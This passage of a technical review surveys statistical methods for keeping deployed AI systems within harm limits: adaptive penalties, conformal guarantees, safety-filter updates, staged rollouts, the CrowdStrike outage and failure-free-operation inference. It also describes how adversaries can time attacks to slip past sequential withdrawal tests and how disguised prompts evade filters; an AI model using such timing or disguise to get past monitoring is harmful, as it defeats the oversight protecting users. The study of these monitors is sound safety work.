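With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0, η = 0.1 and α = 5%, the bound is 16% after 100 rounds and 6.1% after 1,000. The developer doesn't know λ̄ in advance, so nobody can calculate these figures before launch. The proof shows only that the excess over α shrinks to zero, whatever λ̄ is.

Overman and Bayati also construct a case with one situation and two actions in which every round is harmful until λ reaches λ̄, so the early excess is not just a weakness of the proof.

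A developer can avoid the early excess by starting with a high λ. If λ₀ = 10, the system takes the baseline on every round until λ falls below 1. At 0.005 per round, this takes 1,800 rounds, during which the system does no harm but also nothing useful. Overman and Bayati's theorem, as stated, doesn't cover such a high starting value, but Lekeufack and colleagues note that the long-run result still holds.

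An overcautious start corrects itself here, unlike an oversized norm in SafeOpt. Not knowing λ̄ therefore causes delay but doesn't reduce safety, at least until the system first takes an action other than the baseline.

A larger step size also reduces the early excess. With η = 1, the bound after 100 rounds is 7% instead of 16%. But each failure then raises λ by 0.95, so the agent in the file example would overshoot after every deletion. It would leave the files alone in 9 of every 20 rounds, although archiving them would be harmless.

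### Finding the margin by failing

Suppose the agent faces the same choice about the shared drive in every round, λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and only deletion is harmful. The agent deletes files in each of the first five rounds, which raises λ to 0.475. It then archives files for five rounds while λ falls to 0.45, and deletes files again in round 11. After that, it deletes files once every 20 rounds for as long as it runs. The average loss is 10% after 100 rounds and 5.5% after 1,000, both within the bound.

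A fixed λ of 0.5 would have prevented every deletion and still let the agent archive files. The rule never settles there because every harmless round lowers λ. Failures raise it, but the reductions outweigh the increases until the failure rate reaches α. The system therefore finds the edge of the safe region by repeatedly crossing it. In practice, α becomes the rate of harm the company will get, and not just a limit, unless the system does less harm than that even with no penalty.

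Continually relaxing the margin makes more sense when conditions change. Overman and Bayati simulated an agent crossing a grid with animals, which were common in summer and scarce in winter. They compared their method, which adjusts λ, with a fixed λ of 0.2. When both methods harmed animals in about 22.5% of steps, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjusted λ and 62 with the fixed one. With the fixed λ, the agent once waited 33 steps in a row in winter, when there were few animals to avoid.

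In two illustrative runs, the adjusted agent harmed fewer animals than the fixed one in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), for totals of 116 and 107. Overman and Bayati regard the extra winter harm as the correct trade-off, since the agent explored more of the grid. The extra harm also follows directly from the rule, which lets the agent take more risks when the world becomes safer, until harm returns to the permitted rate.

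A long quiet period creates another problem if nothing stops λ from falling below zero. A negative λ turns the penalty into a bonus for actions that the overseers score differently from the baseline. Suppose λ starts at 0 and the first 1,000 rounds pass without harm because no attacker has found the system yet. λ is then −5, and it would take 53 harmful rounds in a row to bring it back to 0. The long-run guarantee still holds, since the quiet period offsets the failures in the average. A floor at zero prevents this problem without weakening the bound. Overman and Bayati use a floor in one of their experiments but not in their general algorithm.

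### The text-game experiment

Overman and Bayati tested their method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. At each step, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated about five available actions for their value in the game. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust.

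Separate calls to Sonnet counted the ethical violations in each action, using the benchmark's 13 categories. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. Each run began with λ = 0 and η = 0.1 and lasted 100 steps. Overman and Bayati ran two games, *Hero of Kendrickstone* and *Pendragon Rising*, ten times for each setting:

| Setting | Violations, *Kendrickstone* | Reward, *Kendrickstone* | Violations, *Pendragon* | Reward, *Pendragon* |
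| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

Overman and Bayati attribute the 6.2% result to the short runs, which left too little time for the early excess to fade. In *Kendrickstone*, the highest λ in a run averaged 0.82 with the 5% target, 0.57 with the 10% target and 0.49 with the 15% target, so stricter targets led to more caution.

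The match between targets and results is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it follows from arithmetic. With η = 0.1 and 100 steps, the average loss exceeds the target by exactly a tenth of the net rise in λ. If λ rises from 0 to 0.8, the excess is 8 percentage points. The same rise over 1,000 steps would give an excess of 0.8 points. This would be true even if the overseers scored actions at random, as long as they never gave a harmful action exactly the same scores as the baseline.

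The rewards are better evidence of how good the overseers were. In *Kendrickstone*, the agent with a 15% target earned about as much as the agent with no penalty and committed far fewer violations. In *Pendragon*, the same target reduced the reward by about a fifth. With a 5% target in *Kendrickstone*, the gain over always taking the baseline was small compared with the variation between runs.

The test also gave the method information that a real deployment would lack, because Sonnet labelled every action before the agent chose one. A developer with reliable labels at that stage could forbid the violations directly. The same labels defined both the baseline and the loss, so the baseline was guaranteed to score 0%.

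In a separate code-editing experiment, the rate of harmful changes also stayed close to its targets.

### What the rule needs

The bound depends on a safe baseline, meaning one whose rate of harm is no higher than α. Suppose α is 5%, but leaving the files alone causes harm in 10% of rounds because the drive fills up. Then λ rises indefinitely, the agent eventually stops touching the files, and the rate of harm stays at 10%.

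Standing still wasn't always safe for the robot either. When the planner that used adaptive conformal inference had no path left, the robot stopped, and pedestrians sometimes walked into it. The recorded pedestrians couldn't step aside as real ones might, but a car that stops on a motorway can also be hit. Lekeufack and colleagues allow for systems that can't become safe at once. Their version of the proof requires only that K cautious rounds in a row bring the average loss down to α, and K then replaces the 1 in the bound.

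The rule also needs someone to observe the losses. Overman and Bayati analyze the effect of late or unreliable observations. If every loss becomes known within D rounds, the bound rises by D/(t + 1), because the system may make D more decisions before the first failure has any effect. A delay of 50 rounds raises the earlier bound after 1,000 rounds from 6.1% to 11.1%.

Random errors in the reported losses matter less over time if they average to zero. They add σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/(t + 1)) to the bound, which then holds with probability 1 − δ at any chosen round. For errors of typical size σ = 0.5 and δ = 5%, the added term is 3.9 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 0.4 after 100,000.

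Errors that all go in one direction don't average out over time. If users report only half of the harmful outcomes, the rule holds the *reported* rate at 5% while the true rate settles at 10%. A chatbot filter is likely to have this problem, since its misses rarely lead to complaints. More rounds would not reveal the error, because the company's records would show the system meeting its target.

Finally, the harm has to be recoverable. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a factory robot that picked items from a conveyor belt, with λ as the belt's speed. The rule kept failed grasps within 5% and did as well as a controller that knew the true failure rates. A dropped item does little harm, so the factory can find the right speed by dropping some. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring for those separately.

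A company could set α to 0, so that λ never falls. The same sum then limits total harmful rounds to (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1, however long the system runs. In the file example, the agent would delete files five times and never again. With η = 1, it would delete them once and then do nothing forever, which amounts to withdrawing a product after its first accident. That may be sensible for a new kind of machine, but it doesn't help if the company had to prevent the first accident.

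### Learning from few labels

Most deployed systems never receive feedback on whether a particular decision was right. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case, in which the system either makes a prediction or requests the correct label in each round, and never receives feedback on the predictions it makes. A safety monitor that handles most messages alone and passes a few to a human reviewer works this way.

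The method keeps a weight for each of several thresholds. Over T rounds, it collects labels in a random fraction T^(−1/3) of them, which is 5% for 8,000 rounds. One label shows how every threshold would have performed on that message, so the method can update all the weights. In that example, it counts each label about 20 times to make up for the rounds without one. In the other rounds, it picks a threshold at random, favouring those with high weights, and outputs every category that the threshold allows.

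If there are m thresholds and the user sets a level β, the expected share of rounds with a correct prediction is at least

β − (2√(ln m) + 1) / T^(1/3)

This guarantee stays weak for a long time because labels are scarce. With 32 thresholds and β = 95%, the bound is 71% after 8,000 rounds and 90% after a million. It would take about 105 million rounds to come within one percentage point of β. The formula is slightly conservative because it counts every label request as an error.

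Skalse and colleagues tested the method on prompts that were either safe or posed one of 13 kinds of risk. They trained a small classifier on ordinary prompts only, and its accuracy fell from 79% on those to 59% on prompts disguised to get past a filter. The method stayed above its guaranteed level on both ordinary and disguised prompts. It needed larger sets of categories than adaptive conformal inference to be right equally often, but the gap was small given that it received about 5% of the labels and adaptive conformal inference received all of them.

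The sets may still be too large to act on. In one test on disguised prompts, with β = 75%, they contained three categories on average and included the right one 72% of the time. If a set contains both "safe" and two kinds of risk, the company still has to decide whether to block the message.

The proof also assumes that the sequence of messages is fixed in advance. An attacker may know everything about the classifier and the algorithm, but can't choose the next message after seeing how the system handled the last one. Overman and Bayati's bound has no such restriction, but it requires observing every loss. Whether this method can protect against attackers who adapt when only a few labels are available is an open problem.

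*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) relies on user complaints instead of random checks. It turns reported mistakes into written rules for an AI agent's safety filter. It applies a broad rule only if a cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy is high enough, and it uses the original filter if no rule applies. The estimate depends on the amount of evidence. At the 5% level, a rule that was right in one case out of one gets an estimate of 22%, and a rule that was right in 20 out of 20 gets 87%.

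In simulated deployments, this raised the filter's F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms, from 0.818 to 0.962 (1 is perfect). When Kim and colleagues reversed 20% of the reports at random, the score was 0.917, and without the cautious estimates it fell to 0.854. But the simulation reported every mistake at the end of each day, including every harmful action the filter had let through. The experiment therefore tests the method against wrong reports much more thoroughly than against missing ones. The method also has no guarantee for the filter as a whole.

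### Certificates that hold at every round

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, give the example of a hospital with its own medical chatbot. Its contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of doses, drug conflicts and citations. This limit has to hold throughout the year, because a good yearly average doesn't undo a cluster of failures in the first week.

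Their method starts by releasing nothing. The chatbot still drafts an answer to every question, and the automatic check grades every draft. For each of 15 confidence thresholds, the method keeps a running bet that answers passing the threshold fail less than 5% of the time. Each bet starts at 1, and after every answer that passes the threshold, the method multiplies it by

1 − b(f − α)

where f is 1 if the answer failed the check and 0 if it didn't, and b is a stake chosen before the result is known. If the true failure rate is 5% or more, the bet can't be expected to grow. *Ville's inequality*, a classical result in probability, then says that its chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. The hospital can therefore look at the bets as often as it likes and start releasing answers as soon as one is high enough. It uses the most permissive threshold that has been certified in this way.

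The method divides a total δ of 5% among the 15 thresholds by certifying a threshold when its bet reaches 600. Under Khosravi and Huo's formula for the stakes, a chatbot that never made a mistake would need about 2,300 graded answers to reach that level. With a target of 20%, which they used in five of their eight main tests, it would need just over 100.

The chatbot can produce those answers from real questions without any patient seeing them. This responds directly to the third premise of the circular argument, because the hospital learns how the chatbot performs on real cases before anyone relies on it. The approach works only because a machine can grade an unreleased answer. If the harm depends on what a patient does with the advice, no one can observe that harm until the hospital releases the answer.

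The theorem guarantees less than the contract requires. With high probability, the failure rate among released answers stays within α plus an allowance at every round, and the allowance shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of released answers. After 100 answers, even a standard bound for one fixed moment would need an allowance of 12 percentage points, and a bound that holds at all moments at once needs more. The hospital's failure rate could therefore be well above α in the first week without contradicting the theorem.

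The proof also assumes that failures never become less frequent as confidence falls, and that a threshold that has become safe stays safe. A change in the hospital's patients could break the second assumption. Khosravi and Huo offer a version that discards all certificates at fixed intervals and starts again. Each restart uses about 100 to 400 rounds.

Khosravi and Huo tested their method on 16 difficult orderings of exam questions, designed to imitate sudden shifts, with ten runs of each. Its failure rate never exceeded the limit. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the limit in 15 of the 16, which is unsurprising because it guarantees only a long-run average. But Khosravi and Huo's method released no answers in nine of the orderings, which contradicts the claim in their abstract that it avoided such refusals in every test.

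A hospital with an instant automatic check could more simply withhold every answer that fails. Adjusting the margin during deployment is worth doing when the check is too slow or too expensive to run before each release. For the chatbot filter, a reliable check is hard to get, because a program that could tell whether any answer was dangerous would already be the filter the company needs.

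## Staged rollouts and limits on exposure

Many harms appear only when people use a product, so a company can't find them by grading answers before users see them. In a *staged rollout*, a developer releases a new version to a small share of users, watches for harm, and then releases it to more people, waits, or withdraws it. The *exposure* at each stage is the number of people, cases or hours of use, and capping it limits how much harm can happen before the next decision. Staged rollouts are the usual basis for rejecting the fourth premise of the circular argument, that deploying without good grounds for the guarantee is unacceptable. Web and app companies use them routinely, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends them for access to AI models.

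A fixed release timetable, such as the seven-day schedule Apple's App Store offers developers for updates, slows the spread of a bad update. It is a weaker precaution than a rollout that depends on results, because on its own it expands exposure at the same rate even when the results are bad or too sparse to interpret.

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system from the ride-hailing company Uber and distinguishes staged rollouts from A/B tests, which randomly split users between two versions. A standard A/B test measures whether a feature succeeds, with one analysis at the end, while a staged rollout checks continuously whether the feature is making anything worse. The two often share a random control group. A company may still need a staged rollout after a successful A/B test, because a feature that worked in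 two cities can fail in others.

### What a stage without harm allows

Suppose a chatbot company with ten million users gives a new version to 100,000 of them, and none is harmed. If every user independently has the same chance p of being harmed, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls below 5% when p is above about 3 in 100,000, which is therefore a 95% upper bound on the risk. At that risk, a launch to all ten million users would harm about 300 people.

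After n users without harm, the bound is roughly 3/n. If the company expands to 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of its users, and sees no harm at any stage, it faces these figures:

| Users so far, none harmed | 95% upper bound on risk | New users in next stage | Expected harms in next stage at that risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 30 per million | 400,000 | 12 |
| 500,000 | 6 per million | 1,500,000 | 9 |
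| 2,000,000 | 1.5 per million | 3,000,000 | 4.5 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.6 per million | 5,000,000 | 3 |

Expanding in steps reduces the harm the company might do before its next decision from about 300 cases to about a dozen, as long as the company notices the harm and stops. The company can't use the table to choose the size of the first stage, because there is no bound until there are users.

### A test that engineers can check every hour

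Zhao and colleagues compare users of the new version with an equally large control group. Their engineers check the results every hour so they can stop a bad rollout quickly. An ordinary statistical test isn't designed for repeated checks. If its false-alarm rate is 5% for a single check and an engineer applies it ten times to a growing dataset, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

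A *sequential test* allows for repeated checks by using a wider interval around the observed difference:

difference ± √( [V(V + τ)/τ] · [2 ln(1/q) + ln((V + τ)/V)] )

Here V is the variance of the difference between the two groups' averages, q is the permitted false-alarm rate over all the checks, and τ sets the size of difference the test is best at finding. Suppose 70% of users place an order, each group has 1,000 users, and √τ is 3.5 percentage points. With q = 5%, the interval is ±6.4 points, compared with ±4.0 for a test that the engineer applies only once.

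The formula assumes independent observations, but one person may use the app many times. Zhao and colleagues correct for this by dividing users into ten random groups and measuring how much the result changes when they leave out each group in turn.

A test may raise no alarm only because it has too little data. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulates a gate that approves any upgrade unless it detects harm in some group of cases. The gate let a harmful upgrade through in 93% to 99.7% of trials, and more often when it checked more groups. To reduce this risk, Zhao and colleagues require enough data to have a good chance of detecting a decline of a chosen size before they release a feature to everyone. By their formula, a 90% chance of detecting a 3.5-point fall in orders requires about 5,800 users in each group, and detecting a fall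 one-tenth as large requires a hundred times as many.

### Choosing the size of the next stage

The sequential test can stop a rollout, but the company also needs a rule for expanding it. Zhao and colleagues compare a timetable, a rule that aims for enough data to detect a chosen effect, and a rule based on a *harm budget*, the total harm the company will accept during the rollout. The budget rule requires

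P(N·d ≥ C | data) ≤ R

where N is the total number of users exposed, d is the average harm per user, C is the harm budget and R is the accepted chance of reaching it. If the current estimate of d has mean m and standard deviation s, the largest permitted N is

N = C / (m + z·s)

with z = 1.28 for R = 10%. The company subtracts the users it has already exposed to get the size of the next stage.

Suppose a company accepts a 10% chance of losing 100 or more orders. It starts with the pessimistic prior that Zhao and colleagues use in their tests, an expected loss of 5 orders per 100 users with a standard deviation of 2.8. The first stage can then include 1,159 users. If they order as often as the control group, the estimated loss falls to 1.6 orders per 100 users, and the next stage can add 1,632 users.

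If the two groups continue to behave alike, exposure levels off at about 8,700 users. The estimate of average harm becomes more certain as data accumulate, but the uncertainty about total harm grows with the number of users. Under this rule alone, even a harmless version would never reach all ten million users. Zhao and colleagues therefore use it only up to 50% of users, and base the final step on whether the test has enough data.

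The harm budget therefore limits losses during the rollout but not after the full launch. A version that loses 1 order per 100 users would usually pass a test designed to detect a 3.5-point fall. After launch, the company would lose 100,000 orders among ten million users, a thousand times the budget.

(The formula that Zhao and colleagues print for the share of users also has "max" and "min" the wrong way round. An engineer who followed it literally would give the new version to at least half of all users at every step.)

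They tested the rules 200 times each on a week of real app data, to which they added an artificial harmful change averaging 5%:

| Rule | Hours to detect harmful version | Hours to fully release harmless version | Harmful rollouts over budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow timetable (1%, 5%, 20%, 50%) | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Fast timetable (1%, 10%, 20%, 50%) | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Enough data to detect effect | 54 | 60 | 14% |
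| Harm budget, R = 10% | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The harm-budget rule was faster than the slow timetable, but on simulated data it went over budget twice as often as the timetable, which did so in 5% of runs. The rule's advantage is that a company can choose how often it will tolerate going over budget and get roughly that rate, whereas it has to guess how safe a timetable will be. Zhao and colleagues still advise companies to start with a timetable, which is simple and safe enough for most business purposes.

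### Limiting the risk of ruin

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, use one harm budget for the whole rollout and call exhausting it *ruin*. Let Hₜ be the total harm after stage t, and T the last stage. The aim is

P(H_T ≥ C) ≤ δ

They divide δ among the stages by choosing tolerances Δₜ for which (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δ_T) is at least 1 − δ. Each stage must be small enough that

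P(Hₜ ≥ C | Hₜ₋₁ < C, data so far) ≤ Δₜ

The chance of still being within budget after stage t is then at least (1 − Δₜ) times the chance after the previous stage. Multiplying over all stages gives at least a 1 − δ chance of staying within budget throughout. With ten stages and δ = 5%, each stage can have a tolerance of about 0.51%.

Nobody can observe Hₜ directly, because it depends on how the exposed users would have fared with the old version. The method estimates this from the control group. It starts with a normal prior for the average outcome under each version and updates both after every stage. If the two priors have the same mean, the total harm among m users in the first stage has mean 0 and variance 2m²σ₀² + 2mσ², where σ₀ is the prior uncertainty about each average and σ is the spread between users. The first stage is the largest m for which

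z·√(2m²σ₀² + 2mσ²) ≤ C

with z = 2.57 for a tolerance of 0.51%. This is a quadratic equation, so a computer can solve it instantly. For later stages, the algorithm uses the updated estimates and allows for the harm that has probably already happened.

The prior strongly affects how many people can get the new version in the first stage. In the paper's simulations, 500 users are available at each stage, C = 500, σ² = 10 and σ₀ = 10. With δ = 5%, the formula allows 13 people in the first stage. It would allow 132 if the prior's σ₀ were 1 instead.

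In 5,000 simulated rollouts, about 1.2% exhausted the budget, well below the permitted 5%, and the result was similar when outcomes were far from normally distributed. The paper is inconsistent about whether the new version was better or worse in these tests, but it must have been worse, since a better version would almost never exhaust the budget. The method failed to control the risk when the new version became more harmful at every stage, because it uses the results of earlier stages to decide how many people to expose next.

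### Where the budget and the first prior come from

The harm budget, like the risk tolerance α, is a value judgement. Li, Mao and Bojinov replayed a six-stage release at LinkedIn, simulating individual users from the averages and variances at each stage. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their schedule without a budget, but it roughly matched the one the method would produce with a budget of 1,500, a 1% risk of ruin, and most of the budget held back for later stages. A company could use this approach to find out how much harm it has been accepting, but it would still have to decide whether that amount was acceptable.

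Zhao and colleagues suggest a budget large enough for the test to detect the smallest effect of interest. In the example of the 3.5-point fall, that is about 200 lost orders. This is a sensible way to set the budget when the harm is lost business, but for injuries it would mean allowing as many people to be hurt as are needed to detect the effect.

The risk also adds up across releases. A company that makes 1,000 releases a year, each with a 5% risk of exhausting its budget, could exhaust 50 budgets a year. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) addresses a similar problem, the chance of wrongly approving an update in a long series. It gives the k-th update an error allowance proportional to 1/k². If the total allowance is 5%, the first update gets 3% and the tenth gets 0.03%, and the sum stays within 5% however many updates follow. Smaller allowances require more labelled data, but the amount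 grows only with the logarithm of 1/allowance.

Li, Mao and Bojinov recommend a prior with a large σ₀ when the developer knows little. They suggest estimating σ, the spread between users, from a similar experiment or a small pretrial run. The pretrial run is itself a deployment, so the same circularity arises on a smaller scale. The prior also sets how cautious the rollout is, so a developer who underestimates the possible harm makes the first stage too large.

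Excessive caution does little harm here, however, because an overly wide prior delays the developer by only one very small stage. If the 13 people in the first stage show no difference from the control group, the second stage can have about 200. In SafeOpt, by contrast, an oversized norm bound can leave the user permanently stuck.

The prior is much less helpful for rare, severe harms. Suppose one user in 10,000 suffers a loss of 1,000, while everyone else is unaffected. The first two stages would probably contain no such user. Outcomes would then appear to vary little, and the method would expand the rollout quickly. The tests used outcomes that vary visibly between users, so they don't show that the method can handle this case.

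### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, grounding airlines and disrupting hospitals.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company sent out threat-detection settings separately so that it could respond quickly to new attacks, and these were not staged. It released the faulty settings at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them at 05:27. During those 78 minutes, any online Windows machine running a recent version of the software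 could receive them.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault, which had existed since February, to a template that defined 21 input fields when the program supplied only 20 values. In the company's tests and in four earlier releases that used the template, the 21st field accepted anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One setting in the July update required a specific match in that field, so the program tried to read the value and Windows crashed.

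CrowdStrike lists the successful deployment of earlier releases to customers' machines among its reasons for trusting the July update. Those releases could not have exposed this fault because none of them used the 21st field.

After the incident, the company corrected the number of inputs, added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, and began testing every field with specific values. It also began releasing settings updates in stages, first to a small group and then to successively wider groups, waiting at each stage while it collects data. Customers can choose when and where to install these updates.

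A staged rollout would have worked well against this fault, because the crashes were immediate and obvious. If the first ring had been a random 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But staging the four earlier releases would not have revealed the fault, because they would have passed at every ring.

### How early stages can mislead

Both algorithms choose the size of the next stage by assuming it will resemble the earlier ones. That assumption can be wrong even if the developer has measured the earlier stages perfectly.

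One reason is that the first users are often unusual. Companies tend to start with employees and volunteers, who may be more skilled or more forgiving than other users. A chatbot company's staff are unlikely to ask the chatbot about their own drug overdose. Choosing users at random removes this bias, but a small random sample may still miss a small group. If 0.1% of users have a 10% chance of harm and nobody else is at risk, a first stage of 1,000 people has a 90% chance of passing without harm, while a launch to ten million would harm about 1,000. Meta's engineers can also set a health check to skip the smallest stages, where it would have too little data to be reliable, so the checks are weakest when the fewest people are at risk.

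Conditions can change during the rollout too. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that when a company retrains a model in response to changing data, it compares the old and new models while the data are still changing. The changing data may also have corrupted the new model.

Delayed harms are a problem for any quick schedule. Suppose a new version reaches everyone on day 5, but the harm takes 30 days to appear. All ten million users will have had the new version for 25 days before the company sees the first case. KL and colleagues describe pressure not to wait, because other releases are queued behind the current one.

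*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) introduces a sequential method for delayed outcomes. It estimates how many harms would have happened by now if every user in the test had received the new version, and gives an interval that engineers can check at any time. In a real rollout, it detected almost immediately that a new version made more devices run out of memory, although each device could take minutes or hours to crash. But the method estimates only the total so far, so a new version that delays harms can look safer at first than it is, and a harm that takes 30 days to appear can't be detected on day 5.

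Some harms don't exist at a small scale. If a navigation app sends 1% of drivers down a quiet street, nothing happens, but if it sends all of them, the street is blocked. A larger random sample doesn't solve this, because the harm depends on the share of all drivers who follow the same advice. The control group may also be stuck in the same traffic jam, which hides the harm when the two groups are compared. Lindon and Kallus, like Li, Mao and Bojinov, assume that one user's version doesn't affect another user's outcome. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) treats the gap between exposure in a test and exposure at launch as a risk of the test design. To measure that gap, a company has to know how users affect one another. It could sometimes learn this by releasing the new version to a whole town at once.

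Attackers who know about a staged rollout may also wait until it ends, because a chatbot with ten million users is a more attractive target than one with a thousand. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a sequential test that withdraws a system when harmful outcomes become too frequent. Suppose the normal rate is at most 1%, the test covers 1,000 tasks and its false-alarm rate is 5%. If an attack begins immediately, the first harmful outcome triggers a withdrawal. After 500 harmless tasks, the same formula requires 16 harmful outcomes in a row, because it counts the harmless tasks as evidence that the system is safe. Restarting the test at every stage would remove the advantage of waiting but would cause more false alarms.

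### When the first failure is permanent

Withdrawing a version stops it from harming more people, but may not repair the harm already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its update within 78 minutes, yet it took until 29 July for about 99% of Windows sensors to be back online. Those machines could be restored, but if a chatbot has taught someone how to build a weapon, withdrawing it doesn't remove that knowledge.

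When a single failure is unacceptable, stages have to grow very slowly. Suppose the company wants the 95% upper bound on expected harms in the next stage to be at most 0.1. After n users without harm, it can add only n/30 more. Growing from 100,000 to ten million users would then take about 140 stages, all without harm, and this limit would not have protected the first 100,000 users.

Economists disagree about how fast to expand in such cases, partly because they make different assumptions about the third premise of the circular argument, that only deployment reveals the facts. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns about the risks over time and find that adoption should be gradual. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) argues that learning about harms only through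 real use generally favours faster adoption, because problems then surface sooner. His argument is stronger when adoption is reversible and hard to apply when the first problem to surface could be a catastrophe.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning and assume that expansion is irreversible. In their model, a regulator oversees a company that may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by limiting how far the company can expand in each period and revising the limit as evidence arrives. The right limit is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. To calculate it, the regulator needs an initial probability that the technology is dangerous and an estimate of how the damage grows with scale. Koh and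 Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should decide.

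## Inferring future safety from operation without failures

After a stage without harm, someone has to decide how much further use the record justifies. Self-driving cars are the standard example. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. If a car has that same rate p, its chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when

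n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

After n trials without a failure, the 3/n rule for staged rollouts puts the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule can also be used in reverse, to find how many miles test cars must drive without a death to show that their death rate is below a chosen limit. For a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would need about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

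A commercial fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would be much faster, taking about 20 months. Robotaxis now operate on a large scale, and Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that Waymo had opened its service to the public in ten US cities by early 2026. But a company can't use miles driven with passengers to justify its decision to start carrying them, because those miles come after the decision.

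Aircraft software has even stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a 10-hour flight. It would fail on average once every 10 billion hours, so engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

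They also asked whether engineers could reach the target sooner by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, removing the first few bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year and called such requirements "ultra-high". Western aviation regulators deal with the problem by requiring developers to show that they followed high-quality practices, rather than asking for statistical proof that design faults are rare enough (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*).

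### Starting from a few beliefs

The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it drives. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability for each possible failure rate, which it then updates with the driving record. But few engineers can justify a complete prior, and when the record contains no failures, the result depends heavily on the details of the prior.

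In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs, then uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to the RAND problem.

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and states no belief about the other 10%. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 100 times safer and the 10% just above the human rate. To be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor needs

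0.9e^(−pn/100) / (0.9e^(−pn/100) + 0.1e^(−pn)) ≥ 0.95

which gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. The same formula gives very different results for other starting beliefs:

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the cars are safe enough needs almost as much driving as the RAND figure, and one who starts at 95% needs none. The two methods also define 95% confidence differently. RAND's means that cars worse than human drivers would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that the cars are safe enough, given the record and the prior.

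### Surviving one more period

In the simplest case, the assessor states only a probability θ that the system has no fault that could ever cause the harm in question. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) show what this belief implies.

Before any operation, the chance of surviving the first period is at least θ. The assessor can't claim more, because a faulty system might fail immediately. With θ = 0.9, the worst-case chance is 0.90.

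Now suppose the system survives a period of T independent tasks. If a faulty system fails on each task with probability q, its chance of surviving a period is s = (1 − q)ᵀ. By Bayes' rule, the chance of surviving a second period of the same length is

R = [θ + (1 − θ)E(s²)] / [θ + (1 − θ)E(s)]

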